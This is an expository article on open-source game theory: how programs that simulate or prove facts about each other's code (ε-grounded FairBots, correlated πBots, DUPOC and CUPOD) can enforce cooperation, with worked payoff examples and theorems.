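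In the giving game without errors, every *r* from 0.35 to 1 deters deviation at ε = 0.05, so equilibrium alone doesn't determine which *r* to use. The equilibrium programs never punish each other, so the severity of punishment affects their payoffs only against opponents outside the equilibrium.

One option is to punish in proportion to the offence, which the FairBot already does. At ε = 0.05 it defects 4.75 percent of the time against an opponent that defects 5 percent of the time. The opponent gains 0.05 from defecting and loses about 0.14 from the punishment. The FairBot doesn't need to estimate the opponent's rate of defection, because running the opponent twenty times and copying one of the results at random would make it defect exactly as often as running it once.

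A harsher program might run the opponent twenty times and defect if any of the runs defects. It would then punish the 95 percent cooperator with probability

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64,

which costs the opponent about 1.92 for a gain of 0.05. A program that always cooperates would fare just as badly if the simulating program misread 5 percent of its actions. At an error rate of 1 percent, it would still suffer retaliation 18 percent of the time.

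This rule deters small offences very strongly but gives an opponent no reason to defect less once punishment is likely anyway. An opponent that defects a tenth of the time has an expected payoff of 0.46, and one that always defects gets 1. So an author who can't get their program's defection rate well below 10 percent has a reason to submit an unconditional defector instead.

A tolerant threshold avoids punishing small lapses, but it needs many samples. Suppose a programmer wants to accept opponents that cooperate 95 percent of the time and punish those that cooperate 85 percent of the time, with about a 5 percent chance of error in each case. The standard sample-size formula for comparing two proportions gives

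*n* ≈ [1.645(√(0.05 × 0.95) + √(0.15 × 0.85))/0.10]² ≈ 90,

where 1.645 is the number of standard deviations that leaves 5 percent in one tail of a normal distribution. With 90 samples and punishment at nine or more defections, the program wrongly punishes the 95 percent cooperator about 4 percent of the time and lets the 85 percent cooperator off about 6 percent of the time. Distinguishing 95 percent from 90 percent takes about 290 samples.

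Because the program's code is public, every opponent can read the threshold and stay under it. An opponent that defects 3 percent of the time suffers retaliation about once in 600 encounters and gains about 0.025 on average. Against the proportionate rule with *r* above its lower limit, an opponent gains nothing by defecting at any rate.

The generous option is to keep the proportionate rule and set *r* close to its lower limit, as in the fourth row of the table. Against the 95 percent cooperator, a program with *r* = 0.4 defects 1.9 percent of the time, and the opponent gets 2.993 instead of 3. The risk is that the programmer misjudges the opponent's payoffs. At *r* = 0.4, retaliation lowers a defector's payoff by about 1.1 on average, so an opponent that actually gains 1.5 from defecting would still do better to defect. A programmer who is unsure how much the opponent gains from defecting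 should therefore set *r* further above its lower limit.

For the giving game, a proportionate rule with *r* between about 0.4 and 0.7 looks best unless unconditional defectors are common. It doesn't reward any rate of defection or set off long echoes of retaliation, and it needs at most one simulation.

Oesterheld also mentioned games in which the players can cooperate in several ways that divide the gains differently. In these games, a program can stay somewhat cooperative while punishing an opponent enough to make a biased division unprofitable. For example, suppose two players can share $10 if they agree on a division and get nothing otherwise, and player 1 considers $5 each fair. If player 2's program demands $6, player 1's program can accept with a probability just under 5/6. Player 2 then expects slightly less than $5 and would have done better asking for $5, but the two still reach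 a deal most of the time. Always refusing would also deter the demand, but it would cost player 1 the remaining $4 whenever player 2 made the demand anyway.

That loss is typical. Oesterheld told Filan that punishing usually means doing something one would rather not do. The giving game is an exception, because the punisher gains 1 by withholding its gift. Filan suggested that a program whose opponent won't join a good outcome could either punish it or choose an action that is good enough for itself whatever the opponent does, and he wondered whether the program might randomize between the two. In the giving game, both responses are "defect". If the responses differ, lowering *r* also reduces how much the program loses by punishing.

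### When a program can draw ninety samples

A program can simulate its opponent any number of times if the opponent doesn't simulate anyone. Oesterheld's figure in the interview was 10,000 simulations. Cooper and colleagues rely on this in a trust game where one player's program runs the other's twice. But if the opponent simulates in return, a πBot is limited to about one simulation per run, so it can't use threshold rules, though the proportionate rule still works.

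Cooper and colleagues sketch a way to take more samples even then. Each program first works out from its random numbers which round of an imagined repeated game it is in. It then runs the other programs on random numbers that put them in earlier rounds. The tree of runs can't be deeper than the number of rounds, so the program can take several independent samples from each earlier round and still halt. But if every run took 90 samples from each earlier round, a run with three earlier rounds would start about 750,000 runs in all, unless the programs could reuse results. In the sketch, programs therefore take repeated samples only from rounds before a cutoff and a single sample from each later round. Cooper and colleagues conjecture which equilibria such programs can sustain but do not prove it.

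Their sketch is also meant to distinguish an offence from a justified punishment, which a program that copies a single action can't do. For each simulated action, the program works out what an obedient program would have done after seeing the same simulations, and counts the action as a deviation only if the two differ. This would stop programs from punishing each other for punishing, but it would excuse a defection caused by a misreading only if the misreading happened again in the check.

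Extra simulated rounds help a program estimate its opponent's defection rate only if they are independent. An opponent can use its random numbers so that it defects in either all of the simulated rounds or none of them, in which case ninety rounds give no more information about that rate than one.

A program would not need to sample if it could learn the opponent's probabilities directly. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (2024) covers this kind of mixed-strategy simulation. Cooper and colleagues describe a construction by DiGiovanni and Clifton in which programs return the probabilities they play with, which other programs can read. One simulation could then show, for example, that an opponent defects exactly 5 percent of the time. A threshold rule would no longer punish an opponent because of an unlucky sample, though opponents could still defect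 at a rate just below the threshold. In most programming languages, however, running a program returns one action, and finding that action's probability means either analysing the code or running it many times.

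## Which outcomes simulation and punishment can enforce

Tennenholtz's programs can enforce any feasible outcome that gives every player at least their minimax payoff, but they do it by comparing source code. Cooper and colleagues studied which of these outcomes programs can enforce if they only run their opponents, as the ε-grounded πBot does. With random numbers that every program can read, they can enforce nearly all of them. Without such numbers, they can't enforce some outcomes, including some that require several players to punish at the same time.

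### A punisher who has to know who defected first

The motivating example is a game with three players. Players 2 and 3 can each cooperate, which gives all three players 3, or defect, which gives the defector 8 and the others nothing. Player 1 can fine player 2, fine player 3, or do nothing. A fine transfers 3 from one of those two players to the other and doesn't change player 1's payoff.

If players 2 and 3 cooperate and player 1 does nothing, each player gets 6. Player 2 could get 11 by defecting, a gain of 5. Player 3 can respond by defecting in return, and player 1 can respond by fining player 2. Each response lowers player 2's payoff by 3. The total loss of 6 is barely more than the gain, so both players have to respond almost every time to deter the defection.

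A πBot can make only about one simulation per run. That was enough in the three-player Prisoner's Dilemma of the last section, where defecting punished everyone and it didn't matter who had deviated. Here player 1 has to choose whom to punish.

Suppose ε = 0.05. Player 1's program simulates player 2 or player 3, each with probability 0.475, and fines that player if it defects. Players 2 and 3 simulate each other with probability 0.95 and copy the result. If player 2 submits a program that always defects, player 3 defects in return 95 percent of the time. Player 1's program then fines player 2 in 47.5 percent of its runs and player 3 in about 45 percent. Each fine on player 3 transfers 3 to player 2, which offsets most of player 2's own fines. Player 2 therefore gains 5 by defecting, loses 2.85 to player 3's retaliation, and loses only about 0.07 to the fines.

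Other probabilities don't help. Even if player 3 copies player 2 every time, player 2 loses 3 plus three times player 1's chance of simulating player 2 minus its chance of simulating player 3. For this loss to reach 5, the first chance must exceed the second by at least two thirds, but deterring player 3 requires the reverse. Cooper and colleagues also check a program that fines the player it did not simulate, and it leads to the same contradiction.

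### Working out the time step first

Their solution is for a program to settle how deep it is in the chain before it simulates anyone, and then to choose the random numbers that the simulated programs receive. All programs can read one shared sequence of random numbers between 0 and 1. Each program also has a private sequence. The correlated ε-grounded πBot uses them like this:

```
read the shared sequence until a number is below ε
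let T be how many numbers came before it
for t = 1, 2, ..., T:
    take the shared sequence without its first T + 1 − t numbers
    run every program, including this one, on that shorter sequence
    record their actions as time step t
play the action that π gives for the recorded steps
```

Suppose ε = 0.05 and the shared sequence begins 0.40, 0.71, 0.02, 0.66. The third number is the first below ε, so T = 2.

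1. The program drops the first two numbers and runs all three programs on 0.02, 0.66 and so on. The simulated programs find a number below ε at once, so they act without simulating anyone. Their actions make up step 1.
2. It drops only the first number and runs all three programs on 0.71, 0.02, 0.66 and so on. These programs find one number before 0.02, so they reconstruct step 1 and respond to it. Their actions make up step 2.
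3. It applies π to the two recorded steps and plays the result, which belongs to step 3.

Since all three programs read the same sequence, their real moves all belong to step 3 and they all have the same record. A simulated program that receives a sequence starting with 0.71 cannot tell that 0.40 came before it, so it can't behave well only in simulations.

Player 1 can now use the policy "do nothing if nobody has defected, otherwise fine whoever defected first", and players 2 and 3 can use "cooperate until someone defects, then defect". An ordinary πBot could not follow either rule, because it has access only to one opponent's last action.

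These programs halt against each other with probability 1, because every simulated program has fewer numbers left before it grounds. This holds even if their values of ε differ, counting the numbers left before the program with the smallest ε grounds. They also halt against many other kinds of program, including any that never grounds, as long as it doesn't simulate itself, starts finitely many runs, and removes at most a fixed number of entries from the shared sequence before passing it on.

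Programs that halt can still take a very long time to do so. With three players, a run with *T* earlier steps starts three runs for each of those steps, and these start runs of their own, for a total of 4^*T* − 1. At ε = 0.05 the average *T* is 19, and 4^19 is about 275 billion. The average total is infinite, because 4^*T* grows faster than the probability of a large *T* shrinks.

But almost all of these runs are duplicates. Each step contains only three different runs, one per program, so T = 19 involves 57. A program that stores each result and reuses it needs only those 57. Cooper and colleagues prove that with storage the average run time is finite and grows only polynomially in 1/ε, if evaluating π takes polynomial time in the length of the record.

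### Why programs must not flip private coins

Private random numbers could prevent the programs from producing a common record. Suppose player 2's program defects when its private coin shows heads. Player 1's program never receives the result of that flip. It could feed its own private numbers to every program it simulates, but then the simulated players would all share one coin, while the real players flip separate coins. Player 3's program would also use its own numbers, so its record could differ from player 1's.

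The correlated πBot therefore screens its simulations. If a simulated program reads its private numbers, the simulation returns a special symbol in place of the action. Every program then records the same symbol, and a policy can count it as a deviation. The screen also catches programs that read the numbers and ignore them, because no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary program's action depends on the numbers.

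Some punishments must be random, as in matching pennies, and punishers need private randomness for them. By the time punishment starts, the record already shows who deviated first, so the punishers' moves can appear in it as symbols without causing confusion.

### What shared random numbers make possible

Cooper and colleagues prove a folk theorem for these programs with any number of players. It covers all payoffs that the players could reach by coordinating on a shared random signal and that give each player strictly more than their minimax payoff. Some equilibrium of correlated πBots produces any such payoffs if all players use the same, small enough ε.

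The proof assigns a planned combination of actions to every time step. If a player departs from the plan, the others hold that player to the minimax payoff at every later step. If the chain reaches a step where a program deviates, the program is making its real move with probability ε and is otherwise being simulated. It therefore gains from deviating with probability ε and is punished with probability 1 − ε, so a small ε makes deviating unprofitable.

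Unlike Tennenholtz's theorem, the new theorem excludes payoffs exactly equal to the minimax, which is a minor loss. But it includes some payoffs that Tennenholtz's doesn't, because his players randomize separately. Suppose two firms each choose supplier A or B, and both get nothing if they choose differently. If both choose A, the first firm gets 2 and the second gets 1, and if both choose B, these payoffs are reversed. If the firms flip separate coins, the highest equal payoff is 0.75 each. Two correlated πBots can plan to choose A at odd steps and B at even ones. At ε = 0.05 the real move falls on an odd step 51 percent of the time, and each firm gets about 1.5.

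### The pirates

The programs need the shared sequence in some games but not in others. Cooper and colleagues examine this with an example in which three pirates have 30 gold pieces and each can cooperate, defect or hire a lawyer.

- If all three cooperate, each gets 10.
- If some pirates defect, the first two defectors in numerical order get 14 each and the others get nothing. The rest of the gold falls into the sea.
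- If exactly one pirate hires a lawyer and the others cooperate, the one who hired pays 1 for it and ends up with 9. If anyone defects, a single lawyer has no effect.
- If at least two pirates hire lawyers, the lawyers enforce a fair split and everyone gets 9, whatever the third pirate does.

Lawyers thus deter a defector only if both of the others hire one at the same time. A shared sequence makes this easy. Each pirate submits the correlated πBot with the policy "cooperate if everyone has cooperated so far, otherwise hire a lawyer". A deviating pirate gains 4 with probability ε and loses 1 with probability 1 − ε, so all three keep cooperating for any ε up to 1/5.

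Without a shared sequence, each program draws its own random sequence, computes its own T from it, and runs all the programs on shortened versions of that sequence. Cooper and colleagues call this the uncorrelated ε-grounded πBot. It halts as reliably as the shared-sequence version, and storing results speeds it up in the same way.

Pirate 1 can exploit it with a program that finds the first number below ε in its sequence and defects if the next number is below 3/4. In the sequence 0.40, 0.71, 0.02, 0.66, the first number below ε is 0.02, so the program checks 0.66 and defects. When pirate 2's program simulates pirate 1, it removes at most the numbers before 0.02, so every simulated copy also checks 0.66 and defects. In any sequence, the copies either all defect or all cooperate. Pirate 2's program therefore finds defection with probability at most 3/4, and simulating more steps gives it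 no further information.

Pirate 2's sequence, pirate 3's sequence and pirate 1's real sequence are independent. Pirate 1 actually defects with probability 3/4, and each of the others responds with probability of about 3/4, but nothing makes these events coincide. If the response is to hire a lawyer, both others do so with probability 9/16, and pirate 1 then gets 9. Otherwise the lawyers are useless, and pirate 1 gets 14 if it defects and 10 if not, which is 13 on average. The total is

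(9/16) × 9 + (7/16) × 13 = 10.75.

The others could respond by defecting instead. Pirate 1 then gets 14 whenever it defects, since it comes first in the numerical order, and 10 if all three cooperate. Its expected payoff is 14 × 3/4 + 10 × (1/4)³, or about 10.66. Both responses leave pirate 1 with more than the 10 it would get by cooperating, and mixing them punishes it no more than the more effective one does alone. Full cooperation is therefore not an equilibrium.

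The figure of 3/4 is no accident. For other probabilities of defecting, pirate 1's payoffs are:

| Probability that pirate 1 defects | Others respond with lawyers | Others respond by defecting |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 10.88 | 7.72 |
| 0.50 | 11.25 | 8.25 |
| 0.75 | 10.75 | 10.66 |
| 0.90 | 9.87 | 12.61 |
| 1 | 9.00 | 14.00 |

Defecting in return deters a pirate who defects half the time, and lawyers deter one who nearly always defects. Neither works if the probability of defecting is between about 0.69 and 0.88. With the shared sequence, the same program would get only about 9.44 at ε = 0.05, because the simulated and real pirate 1 would look at the same number, and both lawyers would appear exactly when pirate 1 defected.

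The pirates don't lose much here. If all three hire lawyers, each gets 9 instead of 10, and none of them gains by changing course alone. The loss could be larger in other games, since it depends on how much worse players do in the best outcome that needs no coordinated punishment.

### How much a simulation can detect

The pirate's trick works in every game. If a player deviates with probability *q* and bases that choice on a number that all the simulated copies share, each uncorrelated πBot detects the deviation with probability at most *q*, independently of the others. Tennenholtz's programs, however, always detect a changed text, even if the new program almost never deviates.

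This gives Cooper and colleagues a test for any target outcome. Let *sᵢ* be player *i*'s strategy in the target and *vᵢ* its payoff there. Suppose that player *i* switches to some other strategy *s′ᵢ* with probability *q*, and that every other player *j* independently switches, also with probability *q*, to a punishment *S′ⱼ*, which may depend on the deviating action it detected. Uncorrelated πBots can enforce the target only if

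*vᵢ* ≥ min over *S′* of max over *q*, *s′ᵢ* of *uᵢ*((1 − *q*)*sᵢ* + *qs′ᵢ*, (1 − *q*)*sⱼ* + *qS′ⱼ* for all *j* ≠ *i*).

Some choice of punishments must make every deviation unprofitable at every frequency. This condition is also nearly sufficient, since equilibrium programs exist if deviating reduces the player's payoff by at least a small amount proportional to *q*.

For a very small *q*, a deviation and a punishment almost never fall in the same encounter. The deviator gains from defecting against players who aren't punishing, and loses the amount by which each punisher's action lowers a cooperating player's payoff. If the gain exceeds the total loss, the programs can't enforce the outcome. The FairBot failed for this reason in the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 7, 3, 1 and 0. Uncorrelated πBots also fail there, even though they remember every earlier step. Correlated πBots succeed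 for any ε up to 1/3, since they retaliate in the same encounters in which the opponent defects. A defector then gains 4 with probability ε, and otherwise ends up in mutual defection and loses 2 compared with mutual cooperation.

Coordination does not matter in games with additively separable payoffs, where each player's payoff is a sum of separate amounts, one for each player's action. In such a game, a fine of 3 lowers its target's payoff by 3 whatever anyone else does. The folk theorem holds for these games without shared randomness. Uncorrelated πBots with a small enough ε can enforce any payoffs that strictly exceed the minimax and that the players can reach by randomizing separately.

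The opening example with the fines is such a game. If player 2 defects with probability *q*, player 1 and player 3 each detect this with probability at least *q*(1 − ε), and each response costs player 2 3. Its net gain is at most

5*q* − 6*q*(1 − ε),

which is negative for any ε below 1/6. The giving game is additively separable too, because a player's own choice is worth either 0 or 1 to it and the other's choice is worth either 3 or 0. The same goes for the two charitable funds.

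### Remembering the step number

Uncorrelated πBots also enforce some two-player outcomes that the ordinary πBot can't. Suppose player 1 can keep $3 or send it to player 2, which doubles it to $6. Player 2 then keeps either $4 or $2 and returns the rest. In the target outcome, player 1 always sends the money and player 2 keeps each amount about half the time, so both get about $3 on average.

When player 1 uses an ordinary πBot, player 2 keeps $4 in some simulations and $2 in others. Player 1 is supposed to send the money every time, so its policy can't punish either action, and player 2 does better by always keeping $4. The uncorrelated πBot keeps track of the number of each step it simulates. Player 2 can therefore plan to keep $2 at odd steps and $4 at even ones, and player 1 can withhold the money if the last recorded step was odd and player 2 kept $4 there. At ε = 0.05, player 2 averages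 about $2.97 by following the plan and about $2.05 by always keeping $4.

### Taking two samples

The limit on detection comes from the particular way πBots simulate. In a modified trust game, a greedy player 2 keeps all $6, while a fair one still keeps $2. The target outcome is for player 1 to send the money and player 2 to be fair, which gives them $4 and $2. Against an uncorrelated πBot, a player 2 who is greedy with probability *q* gets the money with probability 1 − *q* and then keeps 2 + 4*q* dollars on average. At *q* = 1/4, its expected payoff is 0.75 × $3 = $2.25, more than the $2 it would get by being fair.

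Player 1 can do better with a plainer program. It runs player 2's program twice, once on the odd entries of its random sequence and once on the even ones, and sends the money only if both runs are fair. Player 2 submits a program that is fair without looking at anything. Greed with probability *q* now brings player 2

(1 − *q*)²(2 + 4*q*) = 2 − 6*q*² + 4*q*³,

which is below 2 for every positive *q*. At *q* = 1/4 it is about 1.69. Two samples are the fewest that work. For a tiny *q* the gain from greed and the loss from the second check cancel almost exactly.

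This is possible because player 1 can't gain by deviating, so player 2's program doesn't have to simulate it and the simulations don't branch. In most games, both players need to be checked. Cooper and colleagues therefore ask what simulation can achieve in general, with any number of samples and any way of choosing how deep to simulate.

### The limit for all simulation-based programs

The general result covers every program that uses its opponents' code only by running it. A program may run its opponents only against one another or against programs that obey the same restriction. Otherwise, it could run an opponent against a third program that compares source code. If the opponent copies the output of whatever program it faces, the opponent's output would reveal details of the opponent's code. A further condition rules out punishing an opponent by looping forever.

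Each run of such a program has a depth, which is the length of the longest chain of nested simulations it starts. A player can submit a modified program that behaves normally when its depth is below some number *t* and deviates otherwise. A second program can detect the deviation only if its own depth is at least *t* + 1, because it must simulate a run of depth *t*. Without shared randomness, the depths of different programs are independent.

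In the pirates game, let *t* be the largest depth that pirate 1's program reaches with probability at least 3/4, and let it defect at that depth or beyond. If the others respond by defecting, pirate 1 gets 14 whenever it defects, so it expects at least 3/4 × 14 = 10.5. This is too much to deter it, so the others have to use lawyers. Write *p* for the probability that pirate 1 defects and *d* for the probability that pirate 2 detects it. Even if pirate 3 always hires a lawyer at the right moment, pirate 1 gains 4 with probability *p*(1 − *d*) and loses 1 with probability *d*. Deterrence therefore requires *d* to be at least 4*p*/(4*p* + 1), which is at least 3/4. Pirate 2's program must then reach depth *t* + 1 with probability at least 3/4, which pirate 1's program does not.

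Pirate 2 can then defect at depth *t* + 1 or beyond, and by the same calculation pirate 1's program must reach depth *t* + 2 with probability at least 3/4. This contradicts the choice of *t* as the largest such depth. So no simulation-based programs can make the pirates cooperate fully without shared random numbers, although Tennenholtz's text-comparing programs can.

The same reasoning applies to two-player games. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 7, 3, 1 and 0, deterring a player who defects with a small probability *p* requires detecting it with a probability of about 4*p*/3. Each player's program would have to reach a given depth more often than the other's reached the depth below. This can't continue indefinitely, because the probability of reaching a depth must fall towards zero as the depth grows. Mutual cooperation therefore needs a shared sequence or a different kind of program.

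### What nobody has settled

The depth argument rules out some outcomes, but Cooper and colleagues do not know whether all the others are possible. They also leave open how far their conjecture about programs that take repeated samples falls short of the proven limit.

For two players, the outcomes whose enforceability is unsettled are fairly well identified. Each must give both players more than their minimax payoffs, and no change from it may leave both at least as well off. The third condition adds each player's gain or loss, relative to the target outcome, when only it deviates to its gain or loss when only the other player deviates. This sum must be negative for at least one player. Outcomes that meet all three conditions pass the depth test, but whether programs can enforce each of them is an open question.

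Another example shows that such programs may have to look quite unlike πBots. A government chooses between liberal democracy and dictatorship, and each of 99 citizens chooses whether to pay or evade taxes. The government gains 1 from dictatorship if at least one citizen pays. It loses 10 in a democracy if some but not all citizens evade, and 100 under either system if all 99 evade. A citizen gains 1 by evading in a democracy but loses 10 by evading in a dictatorship. The target outcome is a democracy in which everyone pays.

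A πBot's chance of grounding is the same at every step, so deterring citizens who rarely evade requires the government's program to go deeper than theirs, while deterring the government requires some citizen's program to go deeper than the government's. These requirements conflict, but the depth test allows the target if the government's program has depth 0 on four runs out of five and the citizens' programs have depth 1 on 99 runs out of 100, with a few deeper runs on both sides. No one has yet written programs that enforce the target.

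For most purposes, obtaining a shared random sequence that no player controls looks more promising than closing these gaps one by one, because the sequence removes them all.

### Watching one simulation together

*Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) describes another way to make simulations end together, using a device outside the programs that shows both players a simulation of their own encounter before they act. A single simulation would not lead to cooperation in a Prisoner's Dilemma, because players who have watched one know that they are the real players and defect.

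In the recursive version, the simulated players also have the machine, and so do the players they watch. Each time someone turns it on, it fails with a small probability, say 1 percent. The players for whom it fails act immediately. The pair above them watches that, then acts, and so on up to the real players, who have watched the whole sequence. Only the real players' actions determine payoffs, and the simulated players care only about those payoffs.

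Suppose both players in the giving game cooperate until they have watched someone defect, and then defect. A player who has to choose can't tell whether it is real. Kovarik and colleagues show that it should assign a 1 percent probability to being real, however many simulations it has watched. Defecting gains it 1 if it is real, but if it is being simulated, the players above it will defect too, so the real player gets 1 instead of 3. The expected change from defecting is 0.01 × 1 − 0.99 × 2 = −1.97. Cooperation is stable in this game for any refusal probability up to 2/3.

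The machine is strategically equivalent to an infinitely repeated game in which players discount each further round by the probability that the machine does not refuse. Kovarik and colleagues use this equivalence to obtain a folk theorem, which also covers unfair outcomes. For example, one player could insist on defecting, without retaliation, whenever the number of simulations is divisible by ten. In the giving game this would leave the victim with about 2.7 and the other player with about 3.1. Kovarik and colleagues argue that players will agree to use the machine only if everyone expects to do better than without it. This condition excludes outcomes worse than mutual defection, but it allows this one because the victim still gets far more than the mutual defection payoff of 1.

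Cooperation breaks down if the number of simulations is limited and the players know the limit. If the machine stops at ten levels, for example, players who have watched ten simulations know they are real and defect. Players who have watched nine expect those above them to defect anyway, so they defect too, and the same reasoning leads to defection at every level down to the first. The correlated πBot has the same weakness if its shared sequence is finite, although the potential gain from exploiting it becomes very small if the sequence is long.

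Cooper and colleagues describe their correlated πBots as roughly a decentralized version of this machine, with the shared sequence in place of its refusals. But the machine's players are rational players rather than submitted programs, and they see only behaviour, never source code. The machine must simulate them so well that they can't tell a simulation from the real game. In both models, the shared signal is not enough without the simulations, which connect one player's choice to the other's. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players who only see the same traffic light still defect at every colour.

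### Programs that also disclose what they know

*Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) gives a third way to make all simulations stop at the same depth. With probability ε, its program plays its part in the target outcome without simulating anyone. Otherwise it simulates every opponent once, plays its part if all of them do, and holds a deviating player to the minimax payoff if not. A shared randomization device makes the random choice. It takes a program's simulation depth as input and gives the same result to every program at that depth, so all branches stop together. The correlated πBots do this without such a device, by shortening the sequence.

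Cooper and colleagues point out that one simulation per opponent is enough here because it reveals the opponent's probabilities. The correlated πBots receive only one action from each run and have to reconstruct a whole history. They need more simulation, but their weaker assumption lets them work with ordinary programs.

DiGiovanni and Clifton designed their program mainly to deal with private information. In all the games so far, every player knows everyone's payoffs. When payoffs are private, a buyer who would pay up to $80 and a seller who would accept $60 can fail to trade, because each has a reason to misstate their limit. DiGiovanni and Clifton let players commit to disclosing such facts conditionally. For example, the buyer's program could reveal the buyer's true limit only to a program that reveals the seller's. They prove a folk theorem for this setting, with sufficient conditions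 for outcomes that are efficient given the players' combined information, and no mediator is needed to collect that information. Their programs form approximate equilibria, in which a player could gain at most a small amount by submitting a different program.

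## Choosing between proving and simulating

A simulation shows what an opponent's program did in one run. A program can instead search for a proof of what the opponent's program will do whenever it runs. If the program cooperates only after proving that its opponent will cooperate, no defector can exploit it. Such a program can also enforce cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 7, 3, 1 and 0, where retaliation based on separate simulations is too weak. But proving is computationally harder than simulating, and it works only if the program can reason about the opponent's code.

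### A program that waits for a proof

Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, analysed this program:

```
search for a proof that the opponent cooperates with this program
if there is one, cooperate
otherwise, defect
```

The program that uses proofs is called FairBot. The ε-grounded FairBot simulates instead, so "proof-based FairBot" is a clearer name for the first. A proof here is a list of formal statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule, so a computer can check it. The axioms are those of Peano Arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. They suffice for reasoning about programs because numbers can encode programs, records of their runs, and proofs.

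If the axioms are sound, meaning that they prove only true statements, no opponent can exploit this program, because it cooperates only when it has a proof that the opponent cooperates.

When the program meets its copy, both cooperate, as Vladimir Slepnev first showed. This result is harder to see because each program's search seems to depend on the other's, so one would expect both searches to fail and both programs to defect. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, reports that the dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists he had seen face this question, himself included, all got it wrong at first.

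### Löb's theorem

The reason is Löb's theorem from mathematical logic. If a formal system can prove the statement "if P has a proof, then P is true", it can also prove P.

The condition does not hold for every P, though one would expect it to. Critch gives the example of the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved conjecture. Suppose it is false. If a system could prove "if the Riemann hypothesis has a proof, then it is true", then by Löb's theorem it could prove the hypothesis, which is false. A sound system can therefore prove such a conditional only for statements that it can prove anyway.

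Let P be the statement that two copies of the proof-based FairBot cooperate with each other. If P has a proof, each copy finds a proof that its opponent cooperates, and therefore cooperates. Peano Arithmetic can formalize this argument, so it proves "if P has a proof, then P is true". By Löb's theorem it also proves P, so both copies find a proof and cooperate.

The theorem avoids the regress by using a sentence that refers to itself. Let Ψ be the sentence "if Ψ has a proof, then P". Logicians construct such sentences much as Howard made a program contain its own text.

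1. Suppose Ψ has a proof. Checking a proof is mechanical, so the system can also prove that Ψ has one. Together with Ψ, this gives a proof of P.
2. By assumption, if P has a proof, then P is true.
3. So if Ψ has a proof, then P. This is Ψ itself, and the system has now proved it.
4. Ψ therefore has a proof, and P follows.

In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, a forum post announcing the paper, LaVictoire explains that the two programs cooperate rather than defect because both search for proofs of cooperation. A proof that one cooperates leads to a proof that the other does. To prove that one defects, the system would have to prove that no proof of cooperation exists. An inconsistent system proves everything, so this would amount to proving its own consistency, which Gödel showed that no consistent system of this kind can do.

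The programs do not have to be identical for the argument to work, so an extra space in one of them does no harm. A proof that either program cooperates makes the other cooperate, so a proof that both cooperate makes both do so. Barasz and colleagues point out that the two programs can use different programming languages and even different axioms.

### What to do without a proof

A real program has to stop searching eventually. Critch's version examines only proofs of up to *k* characters, and he proved a bounded form of Löb's theorem for it. Two copies cooperate if *k* is large enough and defect if no relevant proof fits. His result also covers different programs, as long as each cooperates whenever it finds a short enough proof that the other will. Nobody knows how large *k* must be in practice, and Levine lists finding an explicit threshold as an open problem.

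Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, call this program DUPOC, for "defect unless proof of cooperation", and compare it with its mirror image CUPOD, "cooperate unless proof of defection":

```
DUPOC(k):
    search all proofs of up to k characters
    if one shows that the opponent cooperates with this program, cooperate
    otherwise, defect

CUPOD(k):
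    search all proofs of up to k characters
    if one shows that the opponent defects against this program, defect
    otherwise, cooperate
```

For a large *k*, the two programs behave as follows:

| Opponent | DUPOC | CUPOD |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates, simple code | cooperates | cooperates |
| Always defects, simple code | defects | defects |
| Cooperates, but no proof of this fits in *k* characters | defects | cooperates |
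| Defects, but no proof of this fits in *k* characters | defects | cooperates |
| Copy of itself | cooperates | defects |

The last row follows from Löb's theorem. For two CUPODs, let P be "both programs defect". If P had a proof, both programs would defect and P would be true. By Löb's theorem, P therefore has a proof, so both defect. Programs that cooperate by default thus end up in mutual defection, while programs that defect by default cooperate with each other. Simulation has the opposite effect, and two copies of the ε-grounded FairBot cooperate because they cooperate by default. A programmer who switches from simulation to proofs therefore has to reverse the default to preserve mutual cooperation.

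CUPOD never punishes an opponent that cooperates and DUPOC never spares one that defects, but each can make the opposite mistake. If *k* is only 10, CUPOD cooperates even with an unconditional defector, because no proof is that short. If *k* is a billion, it finds a proof and defects, but convoluted code can make proofs about an opponent longer. A commenter on LaVictoire's post objected that cooperating with opponents one can't analyse would encourage them to become unanalysable and then defect. In the giving game, an opponent that does this gets 4 and CUPOD gets 0, so CUPOD doesn't deter defection.

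DUPOC instead gives its opponents a reason to make their cooperation easy to prove. Critch and colleagues count this as an advantage, though it also leads DUPOC to punish well-meaning opponents written in "spaghetti code". Another commenter suggested that a program could include a proof of its own behaviour at the start of its code.

Critch and colleagues also warn that two organizations that cooperate mainly because they don't understand each other may start to defect once they become transparent to each other. Before becoming transparent, they should switch from CUPOD's policy to DUPOC's.

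### When DUPOC meets CUPOD

Critch and colleagues conjectured that DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates when they play each other with the same large *k*. The natural argument is that mirror-image programs should take opposite actions, and that DUPOC must be the one that defects because no opponent can exploit it. This argument assumes that a proof about cooperation is exactly as long as the corresponding proof about defection, which not every proof system guarantees.

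*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) specifies a proof system which guarantees that exchanging the two actions in both programs also exchanges them in the outcome. The system adds two symbols to Peano Arithmetic, one for each action, and an axiom that one symbol equals 0 and the other 1, without fixing which. The guarantee holds because exchanging the two symbols throughout a proof gives another valid proof with the same number of symbols, so a proof search succeeds exactly when the same search with the symbols exchanged does.

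Swapping the two actions turns DUPOC into CUPOD and CUPOD into DUPOC, so the two programs must take opposite actions when they play each other. No opponent can exploit DUPOC, so it cannot cooperate while CUPOD defects. DUPOC therefore defects and CUPOD cooperates. This result holds for every *k*, but only for proof systems that treat the two actions symmetrically.

In this encounter, both programs search for proofs of true statements, but neither finds one. Although CUPOD cooperates, DUPOC finds no proof of this within *k* characters and punishes it. In the giving game, DUPOC gets 4 and CUPOD gets 0.

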